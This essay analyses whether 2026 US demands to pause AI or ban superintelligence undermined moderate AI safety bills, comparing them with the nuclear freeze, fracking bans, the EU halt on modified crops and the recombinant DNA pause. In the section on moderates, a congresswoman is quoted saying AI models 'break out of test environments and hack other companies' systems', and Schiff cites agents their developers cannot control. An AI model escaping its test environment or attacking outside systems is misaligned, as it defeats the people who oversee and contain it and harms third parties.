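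Cappelletti reported that supporters included several current employees of leading AI companies, among them a researcher on OpenAI's safety systems who said that "we shouldn't be playing such games" with superintelligence. On the same day, technology executives urged the United Nations to act on AI, according to Barrett's *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (2026).

At least one moderate safety group did not condemn the bill. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, said that Sanders and Casar deserved credit for taking superintelligence seriously but that "a more measured approach is necessary". Representative Ro Khanna, a progressive Democrat, responded to the week's events by asking for an agreement with China on "basic inspections and safety standards". He had already published a plan that included certification of new models and criminal penalties for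 companies. Both men argued for something milder than the ban without ridiculing the concern behind it. A positive radical flank effect would begin this way, but Steinhauser and Khanna had held similar views before the bill came out, so the bill did not create their positions.

The reaction also focused on China. Xi Jinping was visiting Washington that week, and Trump had just told the UN General Assembly that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI and that America led China "by a lot". Casar acknowledged that some people in the technology industry objected to a compulsory American pause without an international agreement. His bill would direct the new department to seek an agreement, but the domestic pause would not depend on reaching one.

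### Why the Senate testing bill stalled

On 29 September, six days after Sanders and Casar published their bill, Everett and Gold reported that the Senate talks were at a standstill and that the committee would not act before the election. A fuller timeline makes it much less likely that a bold demand stopped a moderate bill than these two dates alone suggest.

| Date (2026) | Senate testing bill | Pause demand |
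|---|---|---|
| July | Disagreements with Anthropic hold up a near-agreement | |
| Early September | | Sanders and Casar announce their plan |
| 10 September | Sources expect the bill as early as the following week | |
| 11 September | Negotiators disagree over how far to go | |
| 16 September | The chance to act before the election has almost gone | |
| 23 September | | Sanders and Casar publish their bill |
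| 29 September | Cruz and Klobuchar report a standstill | |

*Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold, 2026) is the source for the 11 September entry, and *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026) is the source for the 16 September entry. The senators were therefore already arguing and running out of time before anyone could read the Sanders-Casar bill.

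The bill's contents also gave senators reasons to disagree. Cruz described it as addressing catastrophic biological or nuclear threats, but *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relayed a Reuters report that the draft would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the government block unsafe models and override state AI laws. Republicans who dislike regulation had reason to resist the first two provisions, as did Democrats who had fought overriding state laws for more than a year to resist the third. Cruz said he was frustrated and that the committee would have to wait for the session after the election.

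The timing doesn't rule out that the pause campaign hurt the bill. Sanders and Casar had announced their plan before the September disagreements, and Gold described progressives as signaling that they wanted a stricter approach while the Senate talks went on. A Democrat negotiating with Cruz might have asked for more to avoid looking weak beside Sanders. If so, the pause demand hurt the bill by leading Democrats to ask for more, a different mechanism from the one Leicht stresses. But the July dispute shows that the bill was fragile even without such pressure.

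### Money and ballots

Fear of a pause does not seem to have caused the industry to organise. If it had, the industry's political spending should have grown after March and gone against people who supported a pause. The industry-backed super PAC Leading the Future was already running before the first pause bill, and the most expensive fight of the primaries, over Alex Bores, was about a moderate state law.

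The AI super PACs put little of their direct spending into contested races in the general election, even though the superintelligence bill was recent and would have been an easy subject for advertisements. This doesn't prove that the companies were unconcerned about the pause bills, because they may have saved their money for lobbying the next Congress.

Some of the industry's effort went into shaping moderate bills. In October, Politico published a leaked draft of a federal law that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, wrote that the draft was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and would arguably make it legally harder than before to stop the release of a dangerous model. Hashim feared that passing it would prevent a stronger law. At the time, Anthropic was publicly calling for frontier AI development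 to slow down. A company can sincerely want a slower race and still prefer a law that gives the government little power over its own releases, so it is hard to sort companies into supporters and opponents of regulation.

Voters were less ambivalent about data centres, and in November they went against the industry in 40 of 41 local ballot measures. Sanders had become the most prominent national opponent of new construction seven months earlier, and his association with the cause did not prevent these local wins. But the measures were not votes on a national moratorium, and the totals don't show how Republicans voted.

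The election also gave Democrats control of both chambers from January 2027. Afterward, Sanders declared AI a national emergency and repeated his call to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence. He told CNN that people in the Senate were "beginning to wake up".

### Three new proposals, with one Republican between them

By early December, three serious bills on frontier AI were before Congress, all stronger than the summer's bills. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) explain in *The strongest AI bills yet* that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

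The MONITOR Act, from Senator Adam Schiff of California, would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive and would set no binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act, the strictest, would place government evaluators inside AI companies, require models to meet official standards and hold developers liable for unintended actions their models take against other people.

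| Proposal | Date (2026) | Democrats and independents | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Data Center Moratorium Act | March | Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez | None |
| Great American AI Act (draft) | June | Trahan, Peters, Subramanyam | Obernolte, Franklin, Houchin |
| FRONTIER Act | July | Trahan, Peters, Subramanyam | Obernolte, Franklin, Houchin |
| Senate testing bill (in negotiation) | July to September | Klobuchar | Thune, Cruz |
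| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | September | Sanders, Casar | None |
| SAFE AI Act (outline, then draft) | November and December | Beyer, Jacobs | Maloy |
| MONITOR Act | December | Schiff | None |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | By December | Trahan | None |

The FRONTIER Act had three Republican sponsors in July and none in December, and the superintelligence bill came between those dates. Of the events of 2026, this fits the backfire argument best, because a moderate bill seems to have lost Republican sponsors after calls for a pause grew louder.

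But Trahan's bill had changed too. The July version still overrode some state laws, which the White House and many Republicans wanted, while none of the December bills overrides stronger state laws. Hashim and colleagues call this "a remarkable shift in what's politically acceptable". Trahan had also gained bargaining power because her party was about to control the House. The change in what the bill offered Republicans is enough to explain why they left it, though Trahan said she was still talking to Obernolte, so he may return.

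The pause demand may have had an indirect effect, with Sanders's bill making it easier for Democrats to write stronger moderate bills, which then lost Republican support. If so, the demand backfired if the weaker July bill would otherwise have passed, because it prevented an audit law. If the July bill would have died in committee anyway, a stronger bill in a friendlier Congress is an improvement.

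The SAFE AI Act is the strictest of the bills and the only one with a Republican sponsor, which complicates the idea that Republicans leave as bills get stricter. That sponsor, Celeste Maloy of Utah, said that companies "ought to be able to show they've done their homework" before wide release, and that the bill "leaves room for Utah and other states to set safeguards of their own". Leaving state laws alone may have lost Trahan some Republican support, but it appealed to Maloy.

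The bill also contains something close to what pause campaigners want. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a Commerce Department office, could require companies to limit how fast their models' capabilities grow. The Commerce Secretary could order emergency halts almost as soon as the bill became law, though most of its other measures would take 18 months to start. Hashim and colleagues say the limits would in effect allow a ban on fully automated AI research. Officials could slow or stop development when they judged it necessary, which is weaker than stopping now and waiting for permission to resume. Still, nobody would have called such a bill moderate in 2023.

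### What the moderates said about the pause

The sponsors of moderate bills mostly gave reasons to act other than the pause, though one would expect them to mention it if it had become useful or embarrassing to them. The three sponsors of the SAFE AI Act did not bring up a pause in their announcement, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs. Jacobs complained that AI companies' models "break out of test environments and hack other companies' systems". Don Beyer pointed to the same incidents and to a "growing chorus of warnings from experts". The release promoting the July version of the FRONTIER Act urged Congress to act "before the next major incident".

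Schiff (2026) had explained his position in September in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*. He said that Congress had to heed the clear message from experts and executives, and that he had been hearing about the "existential threat to humankind for years". His main examples of danger were AI agents that their developers could not control. Some of the people he had listened to may well have been pause advocates, but he did not present his bill as a response to them or as a way to avoid a pause.

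The clearest use of the contrast came from the House AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which two Democrats, Beyer and George Whitesides, formed with Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican. Whitesides complained that people in Washington too often treated a total ban on AI as the only alternative to inaction. Newsweek quoted him calling this "a false choice" and asking for "smart, targeted solutions." Whitesides was distancing himself from a ban, as Leicht said moderates would. But as the campaigners had hoped, he did so to argue for safety rules rather than to drop them. One politician's press statement is weak evidence for either effect unless votes also show it.

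Leicht also did not foresee Senator Elissa Slotkin's support for a pause. In March he had named her as a moderate Democrat whose AI proposal was independent of Sanders's. By December, Newsweek reported that she was calling for an AI pause and a ban on chip exports, and she compared AI with nuclear technology, which the country had limited before. If other moderates follow, a pause will no longer be a position of the political extremes. But unless moderate Republicans also support it, it might become a Democratic position, the outcome Leicht fears most.

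### Trump's words and his administration's actions

Trump's influence is the most obvious alternative explanation for Republican resistance. He had revoked Biden's order and tried to override state laws before Sanders introduced any bill, and his remarks in September repeated his earlier statements. Republicans who declined to back an audit bill in 2026 could have been following Trump rather than reacting to Sanders.

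Yet Hashim and colleagues report that the White House's SI Force gave frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. (SI stands for "superintelligence", the term Trump prefers.) They also describe the MONITOR Act's licensing system as effectively codifying what the administration was already doing. So by the end of 2026, a Republican White House that had once opposed reporting rules was asking for audits and had some say over releases.

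This is hard to reconcile with the idea that moderate rules were collapsing. But it does not show that the pause campaign helped, because the administration began changing direction around the time of Mythos, and cyberattacks were an obvious cause. Officials can also drop such requirements as quickly as they adopted them, and Biden's reporting rule lasted less than 15 months.

Donors are another possible cause of inaction. Thomas Massie, a Republican leaving the House, said he did not think Congress would "ever bite the hand that feeds it". He was talking about technology executives who write their own industry's laws and fund politicians through political committees. If he is right, an audit bill faces the same obstacle whether or not anyone calls for a pause.

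### The British comparison

In Britain, by contrast, ControlAI collected signatures from parliamentarians of several parties before anyone had drafted a bill, and no single politician became the campaign's public face.

Someone who accepts Leicht's account of party labels might have designed a campaign this way, and the lack of a partisan split is at least consistent with his theory. But the group's statement did not ask for a pause, so the British campaign differed from the American one in both its demand and its method. British governments also normally control what Parliament passes, so a backbencher's signature on a statement is unlikely to affect whether a law passes. In Washington, a few senators can decide whether a bill passes, so each signature would have attracted more attention from lobbyists and the other party.

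An American campaign could copy the method by refusing to promote a pause bill until the bill had a sponsor from each party. The campaign would probably have to wait a long time, and it couldn't stop Sanders from introducing his own bill.

### How much one year can show

There was no second Congress without pause bills to compare with that of 2026, which limits what can be concluded about the bills' effects, but the order of events rules out some explanations. A bill published on 23 September did not cause a dispute in July, and a moratorium introduced in March did not cause a super PAC to form the previous August. A strong version of the backfire claim, that demanding a pause makes it impossible for Republicans to support moderate rules, is also false, because Obernolte, Thune and Maloy supported such rules.

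The weaker claim, that the demand makes such support somewhat less likely, is much harder to test. Suppose someone starts the year thinking the demand has a 50% chance of backfiring. Suppose also that the probability of a Republican co-sponsoring a bill as strong as the SAFE AI Act is 30% if the demand backfires and 50% if it doesn't. Maloy's co-sponsorship should then lower this person's estimate of the chance of backfire to 0.3/(0.3 + 0.5), or about 38%. The Senate bill was likely to stall anyway, given the president, the calendar and the argument over state laws. If the probability of a stall was 80% with backfire and 70% without, the stall should raise the original 50% only to about 53%.

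These probabilities are invented, and a critic of the campaign could choose others. But the stall, which gets more attention than Maloy's signature, is weaker evidence because so many other things could have caused it.

Votes would be more informative than sponsorships. The committee had not voted even on its own chairman's bill by the election, and the first test may come under a Democratic Congress in 2027. The votes of Obernolte, Franklin and Houchin would be especially informative, if they are still in the House, because all three accepted mandatory audits before the superintelligence bill appeared. If they later vote against a similar audit bill that treats state laws the same way, it will be hard to attribute their opposition to the bill's contents.

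## Past campaigns to halt a technology

By December 2026 Congress had not voted on a bill to pause AI, so any claim about how such a vote would affect weaker rules is still a prediction. Some older campaigns to halt a technology have ended, and their results are known. The same four questions apply to each: who asked for the halt, which party's leaders took up the demand, whether the parties moved apart on the issue, and what weaker rule followed.

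| Campaign | Who asked for the halt | Leaders who adopted it | Party gap | Weaker rule that followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons, United States, 1980–84 | A defence researcher and peace groups | Democrats, from 1982 | Wide in Congress, while total public support held steady | Arms talks from 1982, treaties from 1987 |
| Fracking, US states, from 2008 | Residents and environmental groups | Mostly Democrats, and one Republican governor | Wide once people had an opinion | Methane limits in Colorado, but weaker local powers in Texas |
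| Modified crops, European Union, 1998–2004 | Environmental groups, then governments | Left and right, depending on the country | No common pattern | Labelling and tracing rules |
| Recombinant DNA, worldwide, 1974–75 | Scientists in the field | None | None visible | Laboratory safety guidelines |

### How the nuclear freeze became a Democratic cause

In 1980 Randall Forsberg, an American defence researcher, published a four-page call for the United States and the Soviet Union to stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons and the missiles and aircraft that carry them. Several peace groups already wanted the United States to stop on its own. According to Wittner's *The Nuclear Freeze and Its Impact*, Forsberg told them that most Americans would support a halt if it applied to both countries. The organisers tried hard to look mainstream, turning down East Coast peace groups that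 offered to host them and putting their headquarters in St. Louis.

Parts of western Massachusetts held the first vote on a nuclear freeze in November 1980. According to Maar's *A Force to be Reckoned With*, 30 of the 33 communities there that chose Ronald Reagan for president also voted for the freeze. Volunteers later collected more than 2.3 million signatures on a national petition, and in June 1982 nearly a million people rallied in New York. That autumn ten states voted on the freeze, and only Arizona rejected it. Wittner writes that the District of Columbia and 37 cities and counties also held votes, and that the ballots together covered about a third of the American electorate.

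Forsberg planned to spend several years winning over interest groups and the public before bringing the freeze into elections. But Senators Edward Kennedy, a Democrat, and Mark Hatfield, a Republican, introduced a freeze resolution sooner than that, in March 1982. Cortright (2022) writes in *Nuclear Anxieties, Then and Now* that the campaign had little choice but to go along. Democratic leaders endorsed the freeze that summer, and their 1984 platform promised to negotiate one. AI campaigners likewise could not have stopped Sanders's bills, though Sanders, unlike Kennedy, had no Republican partner.

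### The House votes of 1982 and 1983

Seven Republicans helped the House Foreign Affairs Committee approve a non-binding nuclear freeze resolution in June 1982, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *House panel, bucking Reagan, backs A-freeze*. On 5 August the full House voted 204 to 202 to replace it with another non-binding text, which Reagan preferred and which put large arms cuts before a freeze. The Christian Science Monitor's *Despite House vote, nuclear freeze may prove potent come November* reported that the White House had given the vote little attention until the last few days, then called or wrote to almost every wavering member.

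A moderate measure failed along with the freeze. The committee's resolution had also urged approval of SALT II, a 1979 treaty limiting each side's missile launchers and bombers, but Voteview's summary of the substitute (*Key Vote 97th Congress > House > Vote 590*, 1982) doesn't mention the treaty. SALT II was in trouble before the freeze campaign began, so this may not be backfire, though it looks like it. Lowenthal and Freedman (1982) explained to members of Congress in *Nuclear Freeze* that President Carter had asked the Senate in January 1980, after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, to suspend work on the treaty, and that Reagan came into office highly critical of it.

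Freeze supporters said the November 1982 elections gave them 20 to 30 more seats in the House. That was probably generous, since a recession was also hurting Republicans. The Christian Science Monitor's *A strong vote for nuclear freeze* (1982) reported a CBS estimate that 55% of new members favoured the freeze, compared with 49% of incumbents.

The House took up the nuclear freeze again in 1983, and the early votes mostly followed party lines. All 214 votes for a motion to cut off most amendments came from Democrats, while 34 Democrats and 160 Republicans voted against it. In March, freeze supporters defeated two amendments that would have exempted Reagan's nuclear build-up or made the freeze optional, by 215 to 209 and 226 to 195, according to NZPA-Reuter's *Decks cleared for N-arms freeze plea*.

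On 4 May the resolution passed by 278 to 149, with support from about 84% of the Democrats who voted and 36% of the Republicans. The parties were nearly 50 points apart, but 60 Republicans still voted against their own president on arms control.

They could do so partly because the resolution no longer required much. According to the summary in Voteview's *98th Congress > House > Vote 83* (1983), the resolution would not stop the United States from modernising and deploying weapons before both countries had ratified an agreement. Both sides claimed victory. A week later, Maar notes, Congress authorised money for the MX, a new missile with ten warheads. The Republican Senate set the freeze aside in October by 58 votes to 40.

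The campaign then asked Congress for a binding measure that would cut off money for testing warheads and new missiles as long as the Soviet Union also stopped. Members could no longer vote for both the freeze and the MX missile, and the National Academies' *The Nuclear Freeze*, a 1985 survey of the debate, reports that the freeze lost supporters in Congress as a result. Legislators who endorse an AI pause in a resolution might likewise decline to support a bill that would stop a training run.

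### Reagan attacked the freeze and borrowed from it

David Gergen, Reagan's communications director, later recalled that many of his colleagues saw the nuclear freeze as "a dagger pointed at the heart" of their defence plans (quoted in Wittner). Officials from the Pentagon, the CIA and the State Department joined a group that organised speeches against it around the country. White House staff worked against state ballot measures for a freeze, and one anonymous memo suggested using abortion to divide the Catholic bishops, who were criticising the arms race. Reagan said "foreign agents" had helped to instigate the campaign. The FBI found no evidence that the Soviet Union was running it, but in a poll that Time published, 39% of Americans agreed that foreign Communists had duped the movement's leaders.

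None of this changed the freeze's popularity much. Wittner cites five polls from 1983 that found average support of 72%, almost exactly the same as in six polls from the year before. Between the two sets of polls, the Democrats had adopted the freeze and Reagan had attacked it. Republican support could have fallen while Democratic support rose, as in the AI polls, but there are signs that this didn't happen much. Evangelical Christians, whom Reagan was courting, favoured a freeze by more than three to one in a Gallup poll, and Californians approved it on the day they elected a Republican senator.

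However, public support for a nuclear freeze was soft. The Christian Science Monitor's *US public yes on freeze, no on Soviet advantage* (1982) reported a New York Times/CBS poll in which 72% favoured a freeze, but only 30% still would if it gave the Soviets an advantage, as Reagan said it would. California's freeze measure passed by only 52% to 48% after both sides advertised on television. Feigenbaum, Karoly and Levy (1988), in *When votes are words not deeds*, argue that people used these ballots to express a moral view because they gave up nothing by doing so. The 67% support that Verasight found for pausing AI may be just as soft.

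In private, some of Reagan's staff wanted to adopt part of the demand. One aide argued in a memo that the administration would not co-opt any significant part of the movement unless it used "freeze language". Reagan had already endorsed a rival resolution, from the Democrat Henry Jackson and the Republican John Warner, for a freeze at equal and much lower levels. By then, the Overton window had moved at least far enough to include some form of freeze. Lowenthal and Freedman observed that the freeze itself had become less of an issue than whether it should come before or after reductions.

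Some moderate senators, unhappy with both the freeze and Reagan's proposals, came up with a compromise called the "build-down", under which each side would retire two old warheads for every new one it deployed. By the end of October 1983, the administration had put a version of this into its negotiating position. In the Senate, 84 members voted to keep the build-down alive on the same day that only 40 voted to keep the freeze alive. However, the build-down's sponsors had agreed to withdraw it afterwards, so nobody had to vote on adopting it. This is close to the positive flank effect that AI campaigners hope for, since the senators responded to the freeze with a milder plan.

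The MX missile is a less certain success for the freeze movement. In December 1982 the House refused money to build it, with 50 Republicans voting against the funding, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *On the MX, Congress follows public*. *The Freeze Movement Versus Reagan* (Cockburn and Ridgeway, 1983) credited the movement with starting this revolt. But in March a Senate subcommittee had already voted 9 to 0, for reasons unrelated to the freeze, to withhold the money until the administration decided where to put the missiles.

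### Did the freeze push Reagan towards arms control?

Wittner, Maar and Cortright all think the nuclear freeze movement was effective, though Cortright was not a neutral observer because he ran SANE, one of the main disarmament groups, at the time. Maar also lists *A Winter of Discontent* (1990), by the political scientist David Meyer, among the works that consider the movement effective. In Meyer's account, the movement grew because Reagan had shut the usual arms control experts out of government, and it shrank once he gave ground and politicians took over the issue. Its success and decline therefore had the same cause, so its disappearance after 1984 is poor evidence that it failed.

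The order of events partly supports these writers. Reagan began saying that nobody could win a nuclear war in April 1982, about five weeks after Kennedy and Hatfield introduced their resolution. At the end of May he announced that talks on strategic weapons would open in June. A remark he made in the autumn of 1983 is unusually direct evidence of political pressure. He told his secretary of state that if arms control remained an issue, perhaps he should go to the Soviet leader and propose abolishing all nuclear weapons.

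One of Reagan's proposals came almost directly from European protesters. In November 1981 he offered to cancel new American medium-range missiles in Europe if the Soviet Union scrapped its own. That evening, an American official told the activist Mary Kaldor that the idea had come from the movement's banners, according to History News Network. Most observers thought Reagan expected Moscow to refuse, but six years later the two countries signed a treaty on very similar terms.

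Knopf's *Domestic Sources of Preferences for Arms Cooperation* (1998) offers more systematic evidence. His statistical analysis of American Cold War policy, supplemented with case studies, found that protest against nuclear weapons was a significant source of decisions to seek strategic arms talks. Because he looked at more than one president, his result doesn't depend on what Reagan privately believed. But it concerns willingness to negotiate, which doesn't always lead to an agreement.

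Sceptics such as Paul Lettow emphasise Reagan's own beliefs, portraying him as a man who had always wanted to get rid of nuclear weapons. On this view the movement was irrelevant, or even a nuisance to him. Maar replies that Reagan left much of nuclear policy to advisers who detested arms control, and that he never had to act on his dislike of the weapons until it became a political problem. *Negotiating Primacy* (2025) argues instead that after the backlash of the early 1980s the administration reworked the theory of strategic stability to make its existing policies look legitimate. If so, the movement changed officials' rhetoric more than their goals.

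It is harder to credit the freeze with the treaties. They came after Mikhail Gorbachev took power in March 1985, when the American movement was already losing momentum. Wittner responds that Western peace campaigners had influenced Gorbachev too, and quotes Gorbachev saying so, but a Soviet leader had his own reasons to flatter them. I think the freeze probably led Reagan to negotiate sooner and speak more carefully, and that its part in the treaties was small or at least impossible to measure.

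Hardly anyone in this dispute argues that the freeze campaign weakened arms control. The best evidence that it did is a 1986 vote in which the House urged Reagan to seek Senate approval of two treaties limiting underground nuclear tests. Los Angeles Times' *House Urges Ratification of Nuclear Test Pacts* described the 268–148 result as a party-line vote, and Republicans complained that the resolution was meant to embarrass the president. The treaties were modest and had been negotiated under Nixon and Ford, both Republicans, but approving them was now a Democratic request. This fits the pattern Leicht describes. Still, Reagan had opposed his predecessors' arms agreements long before Forsberg wrote her proposal, and the damage didn't last, as the Senate approved both treaties unanimously in 1990.

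Congress eventually imposed a halt itself. In 1992 the House voted 224 to 151 to suspend nuclear tests, then allow a few for safety before ending them (Los Angeles Times, *The House*). Cortright traces the idea of using Congress's control of funding this way to the freeze campaign. But the Soviet Union had collapsed by then, which probably mattered more than the campaign.

Like the nuclear freeze, an AI pause is a simple demand that a large majority supports in polls, that the president opposes, and that opponents say would help a foreign rival. Verification is also a problem for both. Lowenthal and Freedman noted that satellites could see deployed missiles far more easily than missile production, and a training run inside a data centre is more like production.

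The proposed nuclear freeze covered both superpowers from the start, whereas the pause in the Sanders-Casar bill would start without waiting for China. The American government was also the only customer for its nuclear weapons, so Congress could stop a missile by refusing to buy it. Campaigners who lobbied against the MX missile helped cut the planned number from 200 to 50. AI companies get their money from investors and customers, so Congress would have to ban their work rather than decline to fund it.

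### Fracking: bans where there was little to lose

Fracking releases oil and gas by forcing water, sand and chemicals into rock at high pressure. Around 2008, environmental groups and residents worried about their water began asking states to halt it. New York delayed permits that year while it reviewed the risks. Vermont, which had almost no gas industry, passed the first state ban in 2012, and New York's governor, Andrew Cuomo, a Democrat, announced a ban in December 2014. Most politicians who supported a halt were Democrats, but Maryland's Republican governor, Larry Hogan, signed a ban in 2017.

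Texas is the clearest case of backfire among these campaigns. In November 2014, about 59% of voters in Denton chose to ban fracking within city limits. Six months later, the state's Republican government took away most of Texas cities' power to regulate oil and gas, leaving them only "commercially reasonable" rules on above-ground matters such as noise and traffic. One city's demand for a halt had therefore led every other city in the state to lose some of its milder options. Denton's campaigners could reply that they had tried milder rules first. The city had required wells to be further from homes, but companies claimed that the rule did not apply to sites they already held.

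In Colorado a similar demand had a different result. Several towns voted for fracking bans or moratoria in 2012 and 2013, which gave oil and gas companies good reason to want to ease voters' concerns. In early 2014 the state adopted the country's first limits on methane leaks from oil and gas sites, after the Environmental Defense Fund, a moderate group, had negotiated with three large producers. The state's supreme court struck down two of the local measures in 2016, but the methane limits survived. This is consistent with a positive flank effect, although the governor had wanted some limits anyway and companies could sell the gas they kept from leaking.

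Texas and Colorado differed in who controlled the state. Colorado had a Democratic governor who wanted a compromise, while Texas Republicans could override the city. For AI, the federal government under Trump has been more like Texas, though Trump proposed leaving most state laws on data centres in place.

When Hilary Boudet and colleagues surveyed 1,061 Americans about fracking in September 2012, four years after New York began its review, more than half had no opinion. The others were about evenly split, with conservatives more likely to be in favour. By 2015 there was a large party gap, with Gallup finding that 66% of Republicans supported fracking, compared with about a quarter of Democrats. Republican support fell to 55% in the next year's poll, so New York's ban, the best known in the country, had not driven Republicans further towards the industry. The fall is more likely to have come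 from cheap fuel, which made drilling seem less necessary, than from anything campaigners did.

Christopher Clarke and colleagues found in 2016 that people's politics predicted their opinion of fracking much better if they lived far from it than if they lived near it. People near a drilling site can judge the noise, the lorries and the royalty cheques for themselves, while everyone else relies on what they hear, often from politicians they already like. This fits the lopsided local votes against data centres. It is a bad sign for a pause on training, because people can't judge training from living near it.

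Like the AI campaign, the campaigns against fracking combined local grievances with larger fears and faced an industry with a lot of money to spend. But gas deposits can't be moved, whereas an AI company that can't train its next model in one state can train it in another state or country. Gas companies also paid landowners directly, which gave them local allies that AI companies mostly lack.

### European governments stopped approving modified crops

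From October 1998 European governments approved no new genetically modified crops, though this halt was never made law. Environmental groups had campaigned against the crops, supermarkets were removing them from their products, and the scandal over mad cow disease had made people distrust official assurances about food. In June 1999 Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg said they would keep blocking approvals until the European Union had rules for labelling the crops and tracing them through the food supply.

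Politicians on both the left and the right supported a halt to genetically modified crops. In France, a Green environment minister in a Socialist-led government supported it, and a centre-right government later banned the only genetically modified maize that French farmers grew. In Britain, the Conservative opposition called for a moratorium while Tony Blair's Labour government defended the crops. The fifteen countries had different party systems, so no single measure of party division fits them all, but the right did not generally defend the industry against the left.

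The weaker rules, introduced in 2003, required food sellers to label any ingredient that was more than 0.9% genetically modified, and companies to keep records that let officials trace it. The halt ended in May 2004, when the European Commission approved a genetically modified sweetcorn for import. The governments had set a condition for resuming approvals and resumed them once it was met, much as supporters of a conditional AI pause would like. Without the halt, the labelling rules would probably have come later and been looser, because companies would have had less reason to accept them.

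Governments, though, kept resisting new genetically modified crops after they had the labels they had asked for. In 2015 the European Union let member states forbid cultivation on their own territory, and more than half used this power. An AI company could reasonably conclude from this that accepting an audit law would not end calls for a pause.

The United States, Canada and Argentina also fought the halt, filing complaints with the World Trade Organization in 2003. A WTO panel ruled in 2006 that Europe had caused undue delay, but it did not rule on whether the crops were safe.

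Like an AI pause, the halt was conditional, was meant to prevent an uncertain harm, and raised fears of losing an industry to other countries. But European shoppers could go on eating ordinary maize and barely notice the halt, and many of the companies that lost sales were American. By contrast, more than a billion people already use AI, and the companies a US pause would hurt most are based in the United States and give money to its politicians.

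### Scientists paused their own work before Asilomar

In July 1974, the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg and ten other scientists published a letter about recombinant DNA, the technique of joining genes from different organisms. They asked researchers everywhere to put off experiments that would give bacteria new toxins or resistance to antibiotics, and experiments with DNA from viruses that infect animals, including some that might cause cancer. As far as anyone knows, researchers complied.

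About 150 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar, California, in February 1975 and agreed on terms for resuming the recombinant DNA experiments that scientists had paused. Riskier experiments would need more secure laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside them. The National Institutes of Health, which paid for much of the work, turned these terms into guidelines in 1976. Laboratories that broke them could lose their funding.

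No party adopted the pause on recombinant DNA research, which ended before most politicians had heard of it. In 1976, after the pause was over, the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted some of the research at Harvard and MIT for several months, then allowed it under slightly stricter rules after a panel of ordinary residents had studied the question. In 1977 Edward Kennedy, who later sponsored the nuclear freeze, proposed a national commission to regulate the field. Scientists lobbied against his bill, arguing in part that the existing guidelines were working, and Congress passed no law on the research.

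A voluntary pause may weaken regulation by making it look unnecessary, a possibility that neither Leicht nor the AI campaigners say much about. Whether that happened here depends on how dangerous one thinks the research was. The feared accidents did not happen, and the agency relaxed its guidelines within a few years. Lobbyists could similarly cite Anthropic's six-week delay as proof that companies can restrain themselves.

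Like Berg's letter, the 2023 open letter on AI came from experts asking for a halt to a narrow class of experiments in their own field. It also quoted principles that AI researchers had drawn up at Asilomar in 2017. But Berg and his colleagues were asking for something that they and their friends could do themselves. Hardly anyone was making money from recombinant DNA in 1974, and Genentech, the first well-known company in the field, was founded in 1976. Most signatories of the AI letter had no say over the largest training runs, and the companies that did kept training.

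### Famous campaigns are a poor sample

All four campaigns are well known because they grew large or won something. A campaign that demanded a halt, irritated a few legislators, sank a reporting bill and then ended would have left little trace. To illustrate the bias with invented numbers, suppose there were 100 campaigns for a halt, of which 20 became famous, and that rules short of a halt followed 12 of the famous campaigns and 8 of the other 80. Studying only the famous ones would give a success rate of 60%, when the true rate was 20%. The bias could also run the other way, since a campaign might be forgotten because legislators quickly passed a sensible rule.

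Much of the writing on the nuclear freeze campaign comes from people who took part in it or admired it. They had access to its records and saw events firsthand, but they may be less inclined to conclude that it made no difference.

When Congress debated the nuclear freeze, the parties overlapped in their views. Conservative Southern Democrats often voted with Reagan, and Republicans such as Hatfield were to the left of many of them on defence. Few such members remain, so a demand that divided the parties by nearly 50 points in the House in 1983 might divide them almost completely today. The freeze therefore probably understates the danger of a pause becoming identified with one party. The European case is even less informative about this danger, because coalition governments and several competing parties give voters more than two sides to choose from.

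A fairer sample would select campaigns by their demands instead of their results. A researcher could list every bill introduced in Congress and the state legislatures over, say, thirty years that would have halted a technology, including the forgotten failures. The researcher could then compare how milder bills fared on those technologies and on technologies that nobody had tried to halt. Legislators are more likely to propose a halt when a technology already alarms people, so the researcher would have to compare technologies that caused similar alarm.

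## Past campaigns whose boldest demand split the parties, or did not

Historians must infer from election results and scattered polls how far the nuclear freeze divided Republicans from Democrats. For several later campaigns, researchers measured public opinion or news coverage over the months or years when a bold demand became widely known. The Green New Deal is one of the clearest of these cases, and the most discouraging for people who hope a popular demand will stay popular.

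### Republicans turned against the Green New Deal in four months

The Green New Deal is a plan to fight climate change through a huge public investment and jobs programme. Its best-known sponsor, Ocasio-Cortez, introduced it in Congress with Senator Ed Markey in February 2019, seven years before she co-sponsored the AI data-centre moratorium.

*The development of partisan polarization over the Green New Deal* (Gustafson, Rosenthal and colleagues, 2019) compared two national surveys of registered voters, one that ended on 11 December 2018, shortly before the plan became famous, and one that ended on 9 April 2019, shortly after. Pacific Standard's *Did Fox News Quash Republican Support for the Green New Deal?* reports 2,018 participants, which is probably the total for both surveys, since Green Matters' *New Poll Shows Support for the Green New Deal* (2018) gave 966 for the first.

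In December 2018, 82% of voters had heard nothing about the Green New Deal. When researchers described it in a paragraph about clean electricity, better buildings and job training, 81% said they supported it. MPR News' *Climate wind shift?* (2018) reports that this included 92% of Democrats and 64% of Republicans. By the following April, support had fallen among Republicans but hardly changed among Democrats.

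| Republicans | Support in December 2018 (%) | Support in April 2019 (%) | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | 75 | 64 | −11 |
| Conservative | 57 | 32 | −25 |
| Watch Fox News more than once a week | 54 | 22 | −32 |
| Watch it less or never | 71 | 56 | −15 |

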